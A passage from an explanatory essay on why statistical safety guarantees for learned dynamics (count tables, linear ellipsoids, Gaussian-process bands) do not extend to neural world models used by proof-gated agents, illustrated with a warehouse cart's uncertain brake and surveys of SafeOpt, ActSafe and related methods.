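# Why guarantees on learned dynamics fail to carry over to neural world models

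## Learned dynamics as a premise in a proof about an action

The dynamics of a system are the rule, deterministic or random, that gives its next state from its current state and the action of an agent (a program or robot). Engineers write this rule by hand for aircraft and factory machines, using physics and measurements. Kitchens, roads and hospital corridors are too varied for that, so researchers increasingly train neural networks, called world models, to predict the results of actions there, often from camera images. An agent can use either kind of rule to predict the results of a plan before carrying it out.

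Proving that an action is safe requires more from learned dynamics than predicting its outcome does. An agent that may act only with such a proof needs a premise about how the world responds to the action, and a premise learned from data cannot be certain. The premise is usually a confidence set, which is a set of possible dynamics that contains the true dynamics with a stated probability. Statisticians and control theorists can build such sets when the candidate dynamics are finite in number, linear, or smooth in a sense defined by a kernel function. Nobody has built a usable one for the large neural networks that predict images or learned features, which researchers now use to model the most varied environments.

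### A cart, a shelf and an uncertain brake

Take a warehouse cart rolling towards a shelf. Its state, meaning everything about the present that bears on what happens next, consists of two numbers: the distance d to the shelf in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Its action u is the share of full braking, from 0 (coast) to 1. Time runs in steps of one second, and the dynamics are

v′ = max(0, v − b·u)
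d′ = d − v′

where the primes mark the values one second later and b is the strength of the brake, the speed that a second of full braking removes. It varies with the load, the floor and the wear on the pads, so nobody knows it exactly.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "brake fully whenever the shelf is within three metres". A rollout applies the policy and the dynamics in turn, step after step, to predict what happens. The rollouts below use this policy with four values of b, starting three metres from the shelf at 2 metres per second.

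| Brake strength b | Speed after each second | Distance left after each second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8, 0 | 2.2, 2.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.0, 0 | 2.0, 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2, 0.4, 0 | 1.8, 1.4, 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.4, 0.2, collision |

The threshold is b = 0.5, where the cart stops just touching the shelf. Any stronger brake stops it short. The plan's safety therefore depends on one unknown number, b, and a proof needs only a trustworthy lower bound on it.

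### Neural world models

In a neural world model, the whole dynamics rule is unknown. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such models fail and how to defend them, defines a world model by what it does. The network condenses the history of observations and actions, h, into an internal state z = e_θ(h), where θ is the network's weights. Given z and an action a, it then produces a probability distribution p_θ over the next internal state and, in many designs, also over the next image, the reward or a safety cost. Researchers call a model latent if it predicts only the internal state and not the pixels.

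The learned state z need not match the physical state. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but still differ in something the agent needs to choose between safe actions. In their hypothetical example, a robot approaches a hidden obstacle. If the internal state has lost the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path, the planner may select that path, and a delay in execution may leave too little time to stop. An engineer chose the cart's two numbers, so they could not be lost this way.

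Three models in use or newly announced in 2026 illustrate the scale of neural world models. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models that can, among other things, predict future video from a starting scene and a sequence of robot, vehicle, camera or hand movements. The largest has 64 billion parameters, and the video training includes clips of up to 300 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels. At three colour values per pixel, each frame holds about 2.8 million numbers and a full clip more than 800 million. Google DeepMind's newest model, which Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced in October in *Genie 4*, generates a scene while a user moves about in it and changes it. For its predecessor, NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* gives 720p images at 24 frames per second. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* product page lists limitations that matter for proofs: visual details and object permanence can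 drift as a simulation runs on, and interaction lasts a few minutes at most.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a smaller, latent design. The researchers froze a video encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter network to predict the encoder's representation of the next frame from an action and the earlier states. A robot then planned with those predictions. The robot training used fewer than 62 hours of video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026), and the resulting model could plan movements for physical robot arms without training on the particular task. This design is the more natural candidate for a proof because it predicts far less, but its state is a list of learned features, with no obvious formula for "the gripper is clear of the cup".

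Each of these models gives a prediction, or a sample from a distribution of predictions, but no set of alternative models. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that many machine-learning methods are prone to be "confidently incorrect" in novel situations.

### What a statistical guarantee promises

Any prediction involves two kinds of uncertainty: aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data or knowledge. Suppose the cart's wheels slip a little, by an unpredictable amount, each time it brakes. More trials will pin down b and the typical size of the slips, but they will not make the next slip predictable. The spread among videos sampled from a single trained network is mostly not a measure of epistemic uncertainty, although it looks like one. It reflects how random the future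 is under the network's own distribution, and a network with the wrong distribution can produce samples that agree closely with one another.

Learning theory handles epistemic uncertainty with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the error is at most ε. Suppose trial brakings give an estimate of b = 1.0, with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. The 5 per cent refers to the estimation procedure. If the engineers repeated it many times with fresh data, at most one estimate in twenty would be off by more than 0.2. The formula does not specify what "error" means. In much of learning theory it is an average over situations like those in the training data, which can be small even when the errors in rare situations are large.

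A confidence set turns the same idea into a collection of candidates. Write M for the set and f* for the true dynamics. M is a confidence set at level 1 − δ if a procedure computes it from data and

P(f* ∈ M) ≥ 1 − δ.

For the cart, M contains the braking rule for every b from 0.8 to 1.2. The width of M at a given state and action is the largest difference between its members' predictions there. When the cart is moving at 2 metres per second under full braking, the predicted next speeds range from 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second, so the width is 0.4. If the cart coasts, b drops out of the formula and the width is zero. Differences can also grow along a rollout. The predicted distances to the shelf differ by at most 0.4 metres after one second, and by at most 0.8 metres once the cart has stopped.

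People who say that a method has "95 per cent coverage" may mean any of three things.

- Uniform coverage: the stated error bounds hold at every state and action at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. A confidence set provides this automatically, because the single event that f* lies in M puts the true response within M's range of predictions everywhere.
- Marginal coverage: a prediction set contains the outcome with the stated probability, averaged over calibration data (examples held back to set the size of the prediction sets) and over queries from a fixed distribution.
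- Conditional coverage: the stated probability holds at each particular state and action, not only on average.

A method can have high marginal coverage and still have poor conditional coverage. Suppose 95 per cent of brakings on a warehouse floor happen on dry concrete and 5 per cent on wet. If a method's prediction sets always contain the outcome on dry concrete and never on wet, its marginal coverage is exactly 95 per cent, but its conditional coverage on wet concrete is zero. A manager who reads only the marginal figure could not tell that the method fails on wet concrete.

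Conditional coverage is still weaker than uniform coverage, because the bounds can fail at different places in different repetitions. If a plan passes through twenty states, the bound at each holds with probability 0.95, and the failures are independent, then all twenty bounds hold together with probability 0.95²⁰, about 36 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues give the general case, in which a proof covers n steps, the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and the plan should meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Long plans therefore need either a very small probability of error at each step or one guarantee that covers all the steps together.

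### From a set of dynamics to a safe action

A proof-gated agent has an untrusted part that proposes actions and a trusted part that executes only those with a checked proof that they are safe. The proposer can be a neural network of any size, and nobody needs to understand it, because an action whose proof fails is not executed. Safety then depends on the checker, the written definition of "safe", and the description of the world that the proof assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues call this family of designs guaranteed safe AI, and every guarantee in it is relative to a world model.

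With a confidence set as that premise, the inference has three lines.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the true dynamics lie in M.
2. The plan is safe under every member of M.
3. So the plan is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

For the cart, line 2 takes one calculation, even though M has infinitely many members. A weaker brake leaves the cart moving faster at every second and therefore closer to the shelf, so b = 0.8 is the worst case in M, and there the cart stops with 1.4 metres to spare. Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same kind of check for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and legibly. The world model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must validate the specification for every one.

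The inference is attractive because it holds however the plan was chosen, even if the proposer saw all the data and searched a million candidates for one that barely passes. Line 2 covers every member of M, so an unsafe plan can pass the gate only if M does not contain the true dynamics, which happens in at most a fraction δ of repetitions of the whole procedure. If the world is random and the proof shows that the chance of a collision is at most η under every member of M, the total risk is at most δ + η.

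All of this puts the burden on M, which has to meet three demands.

**It must cover every state and action the plan may reach.** A planner searches for actions, so it does not sample situations the way a test set does. Wang and colleagues note that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A model with rare errors can therefore still produce plans that rely on those errors. Suppose the cart's model is accurate on dry concrete but wrongly predicts normal braking on a wet patch along the shortest route. A planner that minimizes delivery time will send the cart over the wet patch nearly every time. Marginal coverage gives no protection here, because the planner has changed the distribution of queries. Uniform coverage does protect against this, and it need only extend to the states and actions the plan can reach, provided someone can prove which ones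 those are.

**It must be narrow enough for some useful plan to pass.** Coverage alone is free, as two lines show:

If M contains every conceivable rule for how the cart moves, it contains the true rule with probability 1, without any data. But M then also contains a rule under which a parked cart hits the shelf, so no plan is safe under every rule in M, not even leaving the cart parked.

The set is valid but useless. Milder versions of this problem arise in practice. The usual intervals for averages of independent trials shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so with a ninth of the data the cart's interval would be about three times as wide, from 0.4 to 1.6. It would be just as valid, but the braking plan would fail its check because the cart hits the shelf at b = 0.4. The agent would have to brake earlier or collect more data.

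**It must stay valid when the agent's own choices produced the data.** Textbook intervals rely on the number and kind of trials being fixed in advance, but an agent chooses its trials as it goes. Suppose the cart tests its brake, recomputes a 95% interval after each trial, and sets off as soon as the lower end exceeds 0.5. The interval is wrong 5% of the time for a fixed number of trials, but the chance that it is wrong at least once over many trials is higher, and the cart tends to set off when luck has pushed the estimate up. Avoidance also distorts the data. After one bad slip, the cart may avoid the wet patch for good, leaving a single unlucky trial as its only record of that patch.

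M must also hold under policy shift, which is the change in visited states and actions when the acting policy differs from the one that collected the data. Policy shift is normal for large world models. *Cosmos 3* uses 61,300 hours of movement data. Two thirds of it is first-person video of people moving and using their hands, and 8.7 per cent is robot data that NVIDIA took from open datasets covering several kinds of machine. A robot that plans with such a model will try sequences of actions that no person or machine in the recordings tried.

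## Confidence sets that work: finite, linear and kernel models

Researchers can meet all three demands if they fix the form of the dynamics in advance. The simplest case is a finite list of K candidate rules, each of which gives a probability for every next state. The engineers compute the log-probability of the recorded data under each candidate, and remove any candidate that scores more than ln(K/δ) below the best. If the true rule is on the list, it is kept with probability at least 1 − δ, however the agent chose its actions. The list can be long, because the margin is only 16.8 for a million candidates and δ = 0.05. But nobody can write a list that is sure to include the exact behaviour of a real brake, so the practical constructions start from infinitely many candidates and restrict their form.

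### Counting transitions in a finite world

In a world with S states and A actions, the dynamics are a table with one probability distribution over next states for each of the SA state-action pairs. An agent can estimate this table by counting. If braking in state 3 led to state 5 in 40 trials out of 100, the estimated probability is 0.4. If p is the true distribution at one pair and p̂ is the estimate, their L1 distance, ‖p̂ − p‖₁, is the sum over next states of the absolute differences in probability. This distance lies between 0 and 2, and half of it is the largest error p̂ makes about the probability of any event.

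Weissman and colleagues (2003), in *Inequalities for the L1 Deviation of the Empirical Distribution*, proved that after n independent samples

P(‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ ε) ≤ (2^S − 2)·exp(−nε²/2).

The factor 2^S − 2 is the number of subsets of next states, excluding the empty set and the full set. It appears because the proof bounds the error on each subset separately and adds up the probabilities of failure. The confidence set contains every table within ε of the estimate at every pair.

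Take 10 states, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. There are 40 pairs, so each may fail with probability 0.05/40 = 0.00125. Setting the right-hand side equal to that and solving for n gives

n = (2/0.1²) × ln(1,022/0.00125) = 200 × 13.61 ≈ 2,723.

The agent needs about 2,700 samples of each pair, or about 109,000 in all.

That calculation assumes that the number of samples was fixed beforehand. An agent that explores freely can still use the inequality, but it needs more samples. The outcomes for each pair can be treated as an endless list drawn in advance, from which the agent reads the next entry whenever it takes that action in that state. The agent's choices affect how many entries n it reads from each list but not what the entries are, so a bound that holds for every n at once holds wherever the agent stops. Dividing the 0.00125 among all values of n, with a share of 1/(n(n + 1)) for each,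 gives such a bound and raises the requirement to about 6,200 samples per pair.

UCRL2, a learning algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) introduced in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, builds its set this way with more generous constants. After t steps in total and N visits to a pair, its radius there is

√(14·S·ln(2At/δ)/N).

In the ten-state example, this does not fall to 0.1 until every pair has about 300,000 samples. The constants are large because the proof requires the chance of failure to shrink quickly as t grows. UCRL2 uses its set optimistically, planning as if the most rewarding table in the set were true, which draws it towards actions it has rarely tried. A proof-gated agent would instead check its plan against the most dangerous table in the same set.

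The most dangerous table in the confidence set can still predict frequent crashes after a lot of data. Suppose one of the ten states is a crash, and no action has led there in 2,723 samples. The set still contains a table in which every action leads to the crash with probability 0.05, because moving that much probability changes the L1 distance by exactly 0.1. Under that table, a ten-step plan crashes about 40 per cent of the time. Reducing this to 1 per cent takes ε = 0.002 and 6.8 million samples per pair. A bound on the crash entry alone is much tighter, since 2,723 samples without a crash put its probability below 0.25 per cent at the same confidence. The shape of a confidence set therefore matters as well as its size, and engineers should choose it to suit the safety question.

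Counting fails for images whatever the shape of the confidence set. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10^29,592 different images. In Weissman's inequality, the number of samples needed for a given radius grows in proportion to the number of states, S. With ten states, the radius falls below 2, where the set first excludes anything, after seven samples of a state-action pair. With images as states, that takes roughly 10^29,592 samples of one action in one exact image. Sensor noise alone means that a camera hardly ever records the same image twice, so nearly every count is zero or one, and the set contains every possible response to nearly every action.

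The table treats each of those images as unrelated to the others, so it does not help that a robot's camera will only ever produce a tiny fraction of them. Even after the robot has braked a million times in front of one shelf, the entry for a slightly brighter view of the same shelf is still blank. Engineers can merge similar images into groups, but the counts then describe whole groups, and two images in the same group may need different predictions. To learn about a state it has never visited, an agent needs an assumption about how states are related.

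### Linear models

In a linear model, the outcome is a weighted sum of features that the engineer has chosen, plus noise:

y = θ*·x + noise.

Here x lists the features of a state and action, y is one coordinate of the next state, and θ* is the unknown list of weights. Suppose that at full braking the cart loses b + c·w of speed in a second, where w is the load divided by the cart's own weight. Then x = (1, w) and θ* = (b, c). Every trial, at any load, now gives information about both b and c, and so about braking at every other load.

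Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, gave the confidence set that most later work uses. The estimate θ̂ comes from ridge regression, which minimizes the squared errors plus a small penalty λ‖θ‖² on large weights. A matrix V keeps a tally of the features tried so far:

V = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The confidence set is the ellipsoid of all θ with

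√((θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂)) ≤ β, where β = R·√(2 ln(√(det V/det λI)/δ)) + √λ·B.

R measures the size of the noise. The engineer must supply B, an upper bound on the length of θ*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains θ* throughout the entire sequence of trials. The true response at every x then lies within β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x) of the prediction, which is uniform coverage.

The ellipsoid remains valid even when the agent chooses its own data. The agent may pick each x by any rule, using everything it has seen, as long as the noise that follows has mean zero whatever has happened before. Under this condition, no betting rule gives an advantage to a gambler who bets on the noise in every trial. A gambler who starts with one coin and never goes into debt therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever holding 20. The proof constructs a mixture of bets that would leave the gambler with more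 than 1/δ coins if noise ever pushed θ̂ so far that θ* fell outside the noise part of the bound, so the probability of this is at most δ. (The term √λ·B covers the error that the ridge penalty causes.) The cart can therefore recompute its interval after every braking and set off as soon as the result looks good, which a textbook interval does not allow. The bound is called self-normalized because it measures the accumulated noise against V, the tally of the agent's own choices, rather than against a scale fixed beforehand.

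Unlike a table of counts, the confidence set gives a margin of error for loads the engineers never tried, and this margin widens steadily with distance from the data. Let the noise have R = 0.1 metres per second, and take B = 2, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. After 200 full brakings with an empty cart, the speed lost by an empty cart is known to within 0.04 metres per second. For a cart carrying its own weight (w = 1), the margin is 6 metres per second. This is too wide to be useful, but it is appropriate because no trial has involved a load. If the engineers instead run 100 trials empty and 100 with w = 1, the margin is 0.05 at w = 0.5 and 0.35 at w = 4, although they tried neither load.

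This works only if the response is linear in the chosen features. Suppose the brake applies a fixed force, so that the speed lost is 1.2/(1 + w). The empty cart then loses 1.2 and the cart at w = 1 loses 0.6, so the fitted line predicts 0.9 at w = 0.5. The true value there is 0.8, which lies outside the 95 per cent margin of 0.05. The error is in the dangerous direction, because the model overestimates the braking. More trials at the same two loads would only narrow the interval around 0.9. Any proof that uses such a confidence set therefore assumes realizability, meaning that the true dynamics belong to the class being fitted.

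Where linearity does hold, control engineers can take the set all the way to a working controller. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied systems of the form

s′ = Fs + Gu + noise,

where s is a vector of n numbers, u is a vector of p control inputs, and F and G are unknown matrices. The task, known as the linear quadratic regulator, is to hold s near a target without spending too much control effort. The procedure starts with N separate experiments under random inputs, from which least squares gives estimates of F and G. A theorem bounds the errors. For G the bound is a constant times

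(σ_noise/σ_input)·√((n + p)·ln(1/δ)/N),

so noisier systems need more experiments and stronger test inputs need fewer. Finally, an optimization program looks for one controller that stabilizes every system within those error bounds and keeps the worst-case cost low. Finding such a controller establishes line 2 of the safety inference for infinitely many candidate systems in a single computation, and the conclusion covers all future time steps, because stability does. In experiments, the method found stabilizing controllers in cases where simpler designs that ignored the error bounds failed to stabilize the true system.

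### Kernel models and the Gaussian-process band

Few real systems are linear in features that anyone can list. Kernel methods need only a measure of similarity, k(x, x′), which scores how alike two inputs are (an input x now lists the state and the action directly). A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. The candidate functions are weighted sums of similarities to various centre points,

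f(x) = Σ αᵢ·k(x, xᵢ),

together with the limits of such sums. Mathematicians call the collection a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and give each member a norm,

‖f‖ₖ = √(ΣΣ αᵢαⱼ·k(xᵢ, xⱼ)),

which is small for gentle functions and large for those with high peaks or abrupt changes.

Gaussian-process regression turns N measurements y into a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). Let K be the matrix of similarities among the measured inputs and k(x) the list of their similarities to x. Then

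μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y
σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

For a fixed kernel, σ depends only on where the agent has taken measurements, not on the measured outcomes y, so a run of surprising outcomes leaves it unchanged.

To get a guarantee, one needs to know how many standard deviations to allow. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the result in the form that matters for dynamics. Suppose every coordinate of the true dynamics differs from a known prior guess by a function of norm at most B, and the noise is Gaussian. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

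|f*ⱼ(x) − μⱼ(x)| ≤ β·σⱼ(x), where β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(d_s/δ))),

for every state and action x, every one of the d_s state coordinates j, and every episode of learning. The quantity γ is the maximum information gain. For N measurements with noise variance σ_w², it is the largest value that ½·ln det(I + K/σ_w²) can take over all ways of placing them. Roughly, it measures how much N noisy measurements could reveal about f*.

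The band is the linear ellipsoid again, with an infinite list of features in place of a short one. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, make the link explicit by tracing a sharper formula to Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. After simplification it is

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

which uses the agent's actual measurements and not the worst case over all placements. The agent can again choose its own data. The function needs no probability distribution either, although the method looks Bayesian. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that an adversary could pick the function, as long as its norm respects the bound.

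Far from the data, the band relies on B. With a squared-exponential kernel, even a noise-free measurement reduces σ by less than 1 per cent at a point two length scales away, so the margin there is still at least B times nearly the full prior standard deviation. To narrow it, the agent must take measurements within about a length scale of every place its plan may reach, and the number of measurements needed multiplies with each added input dimension.

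The formula accounts for this through the information gain. *Information-theoretic regret bounds for Gaussian process optimization in the bandit setting* (Srinivas, Krause and colleagues, 2012) bounds the information gain for the linear and squared-exponential kernels. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2021) tightens the bound for the Matérn family, whose functions may be rougher and whose parameter ν sets their smoothness. *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (Kassraie and Krause, 2022) covers the neural tangent kernel, which describes an extremely wide network whose weights barely change during training. The table omits constants and, in its last two rows, logarithmic factors.

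| Kernel | Growth of information gain with N measurements in d input dimensions |
|---|---|
| Linear | d·ln N |
| Squared exponential | (ln N)^(d+1) |
| Matérn, smoothness ν | N^(d/(2ν+d)) |
| Neural tangent kernel (ReLU network) | N^((d−1)/d) |

These rates determine whether the band ever becomes narrow. Averaged over the agent's measurements, σ² falls in proportion to γ/N, while β grows like √γ, so the typical margin behaves like γ/√N and shrinks only if γ grows more slowly than √N. The linear kernel easily meets this condition. The neural tangent kernel does not meet it for any input dimension of two or more. For a 64 by 64 colour image, its exponent is 12,287/12,288, so each new measurement can be almost as informative as the first and the function remains almost wholly unknown. Vignola and colleagues need γ³ to grow more slowly than N for their proof that learning finishes in finite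 time. For a Matérn kernel, this requires ν to exceed d, so the dynamics must be smoother the more inputs they have. Their safety theorem does not need the condition on γ³, so an agent that violates it stays safe but may never learn enough to do anything useful.

For the squared-exponential kernel, the bound on information gain grows as a power of ln N, and that power rises with the number of inputs. A race car in experiments described below has 45 inputs. Ignoring constants, (ln N)^46 exceeds N itself until N reaches about 10^110. These are upper bounds, and real data that cluster along a few paths can have a much smaller information gain, which the formula from the thesis would reflect. Even so, kernel bands are practical mainly for systems with a handful of inputs. Computing time is a further limit, because exact Gaussian-process regression takes time proportional to the cube of the number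 of data points.

### Where the bound B comes from

The data cannot determine B, the upper bound on the true function's norm. If a function fits the measurements, adding a narrow bump between two of them gives another function that fits just as well, and a taller bump can make its norm arbitrarily large. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports from earlier work that the fitted function's norm tends to be lower than the true function's, so it cannot serve as the upper bound that a safety proof needs.

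Fiedler and colleagues regard this as the central obstacle to using such methods in the real world. They study SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine's settings while avoiding any that might perform below a safety threshold. SafeOpt relies on the same band. An engineer may know a robot's top speed or the stiffness of a spring, but neither translates into an RKHS norm. A year later, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats that, as far as the authors know, nobody can currently derive an upper bound on the norm from typical engineering knowledge.

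Fiedler and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theoretical β with a heuristic, often simply 2, 3 or 4. They tested β = 2 on 100 random functions of norm 10, drawing 10,000 noisy data sets from each. On average, the true function left the band somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, though the rate varied widely between functions (standard deviation 3,882). They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. The theory requires a β above 10 for these functions, since B alone is 10, so its guarantee does not cover the heuristic band, which resembles an ordinary 95 per cent band.

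Researchers have answered the objection in several ways. Fiedler and colleagues themselves propose dropping B for safety purposes and relying on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the response can change with the input. If a trial gave the value y and the noise never exceeds E, the true value at distance r from that trial is at least y − E − L·r. An engineer can reason about L because it is a rate of change in physical units, but someone still has to know it beforehand. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L during operation because the trials needed for the estimate would already have to be safe. Tokmak and colleagues object that L and the noise limit are usually just as unknown as B.

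Another answer is to estimate B from data. *PACSBO* (2024) introduced a version of SafeOpt that does so, and Tokmak and colleagues extended the idea with a proof of safety. Their algorithm generates many random functions that agree with the measurements so far, up to noise, and computes their norms, which it can do because it built the functions. It takes one of the largest norms as the estimate. A recurrent neural network adds further caution, but the proof does not use it. As data accumulate, they constrain the random functions more and the estimate tightens. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate fell below the true norm in 1 per cent of cases, compared with the 10 per cent that the settings allowed. The method also tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials, none of which was unsafe.

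The proof assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that this amounts to having a sampling oracle for nature, and that it places them essentially in a Bayesian setting. The true function could still have a bump between two measurements, but the assumption makes this improbable. The 200 test functions were also random sums of kernel terms, much like the ones the algorithm generates, so the test confirms the theorem only where its assumption roughly holds. It cannot show that the behavior of a physical system, such as a brake on a wet floor, resembles a random draw.

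Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, defend the original assumption, arguing that some prior knowledge of regularity is a reasonable minimum for safe learning. When that knowledge is missing, they suggest a deliberate overestimate, which is safe but slows learning. Tokmak and colleagues ran SafeOpt on a function with norm 5, once with B = 25 and once with B = 1. With B = 25, every trial was safe but the algorithm failed to find the best setting in the time allowed. With B = 1, some trials were unsafe. Vignola and colleagues reduce the problem by applying B only to the difference between the true dynamics and a prior model, such as a simulator. A good simulator then permits a small B, but someone must still bound the simulator's error in the RKHS norm.

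The last of these answers seems the most useful for a proof-gated agent, because it at least turns B into a statement about a simulator that engineers can question and test. All of them still need a premise from outside the data. Once that premise is stated, though, the kernel construction is complete, in that anyone can compute the band and must accept the result if they accept B.

### The same assumption with a neural network inside

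Researchers who wanted to scale these methods to larger problems separated the theory of planning from the theory of the band. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, do this with what has become a standard condition, the calibrated-model assumption. It requires that, for some sequence of numbers βₜ and with probability at least 1 − δ,

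|f*(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜ·σₜ(x)

in every coordinate, for every state and action x and every round of learning t. The inequality is the one that the kernel theorem delivers. As an assumption, it can apply to any model that outputs a prediction and an uncertainty, including a neural network.

Searching over every function inside the band is intractable, so their algorithm, H-UCRL, writes each candidate as μ(x) + β·σ(x)·η(x), where η takes values between −1 and 1 in each coordinate, and lets the planner choose η as if it were an extra set of controls. The planner then finds the most rewarding plan under the assumption that it can steer the outcome anywhere within the band. A safety check can instead choose η to do as much harm as possible. H-UCRL needs calibration only for single steps, because the planner chains them together.

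For Gaussian processes, Curi and colleagues can rely on the kernel theorem whenever the true dynamics have a finite norm. They write that neural networks are "not calibrated in general" and refer to a method for recalibrating predictions on further data, which belongs with the held-out tests discussed later. They also say that β in practice trades off exploration against exploitation, but once people tune it for performance, it is no longer the number that makes the inequality true.

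The change is easiest to see in ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an algorithm for an agent that must learn a task without exceeding a limit on its expected total cost, such as the number of collisions in an episode. It starts from a few policies known to be safe. In each round it keeps only the policies whose expected cost stays under the limit for every dynamics function inside the band, and runs the one that visits the states where the dynamics are most uncertain. The new data narrow the band, so more policies qualify, and after enough rounds the agent switches to maximizing reward. The theorem assumes dynamics in an RKHS with known norm bound B, Gaussian noise, Lipschitz continuity and a safe starting policy. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent respects the limit in every episode.

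In their first tests of ActSafe, As and colleagues used Gaussian processes on two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. ActSafe never broke the safety constraints while learning, whereas a version that planned with only the mean prediction μ did. They then moved to simulated robots that navigate by camera. Exact Gaussian processes cannot handle that much high-dimensional data, so they replaced them with an ensemble of neural world models trained for the same purpose, which also changed how they defined the plausible dynamics.

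| | Gaussian-process experiments | Vision experiments |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | The physical state | Camera images |
| Model | Gaussian process | Ensemble of recurrent networks with latent states |
| Set of plausible dynamics | Every function within β·σ of the mean | The members of the ensemble, and nothing else |
| Ground for believing that the set contains the truth | A theorem, given B | An assumption |
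| Result | No cost incurred during learning | Fewer violations than the methods compared with it |

In ActSafe's vision experiments, a policy counts as safe if its predicted cost is acceptable under every member of the ensemble. A finite number of trained networks will not include the simulator's exact dynamics, so line 1 of the safety inference, that the true dynamics lie in the set, is false if taken literally. ActSafe also gave the agent a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which unsafe behaviour carried no penalty, because a randomly initialised network offers no basis for caution. The paper describes the warm-up as calibrating the world model. The warm-up surely improved the model, but no theorem shows that 200,000 steps, or any other number, is enough to satisfy the inequality that the proof requires. ActSafe clearly reduced violations on standard benchmarks, which is good engineering evidence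 about those tasks and that training procedure, but a checker could not use it as a premise about a new state and action.

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) follow the same pattern in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, which extends H-UCRL to environments with an opponent, such as a driver who refuses to let the agent merge. They bound the total reward shortfall and the total constraint violation, and describe the method as compatible with deep networks. The proof assumes a calibrated model. They note that a bounded norm in a known RKHS satisfies this assumption, but for neural networks they mention only that one-step predictions can be recalibrated. The bound on the reward shortfall also contains β raised to the power of the number of steps in an episode, which is about 3.5 billion for β = 3 and 20 steps.

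Vignola and colleagues come closest to justifying a finite set of models, and their numbers show how much it takes. Their algorithm draws functions at random from a Gaussian process, clips them to the band, and demands that a policy be safe under every one of them with some margin to spare. The true dynamics need not be among the samples. It is enough that one sample lies within a small distance ζ of them everywhere, and a theorem gives the number of samples m that makes this happen with probability at least 1 − δ:

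m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d_s·(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))).

The term φ(ζ) grows as the required closeness ζ gets smaller. Even if that term were zero, the bound would require more than 200 billion samples for two state coordinates, B = 5 and δ = 0.05. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. They used 30 in their Gaussian-process experiments, and for the main results they drew them with a faster procedure that their theory does not cover. The agent stayed within its safety limit throughout. The theorem limits only the expected cost, so single runs may exceed the limit even when every assumption holds.

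Their hardware test used a remote-controlled race car, steered 60 times a second around a pile of tyres. To allow for delays in the motors and tracking cameras, the model takes in a window of recent measurements and controls, which produces the 45 inputs mentioned above. That is too many for a Gaussian process, so they trained an ensemble of five networks on 25,000 recorded transitions and required the policy to be safe under all five. Over 75 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, the car improved on its starting policy and kept its average collision cost within the budget. A version that enforced the limit only on the average of the ensemble's cost estimates had higher costs. Vignola and colleagues call the five-network version an empirical heuristic that the Gaussian-process theorems do not cover, so there is no proven bound on how far the real car's response may lie from the predictions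 of all five networks.

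## Why the set of neural networks that fit the data is too large

An obvious repair for the five-network ensemble is to keep every network that fits the data. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, give a construction that applies to any class of candidate functions. The engineers fit one function f̂ to the recorded data by least squares, then keep every f in the class with

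Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − f̂(xᵢ)‖² ≤ β,

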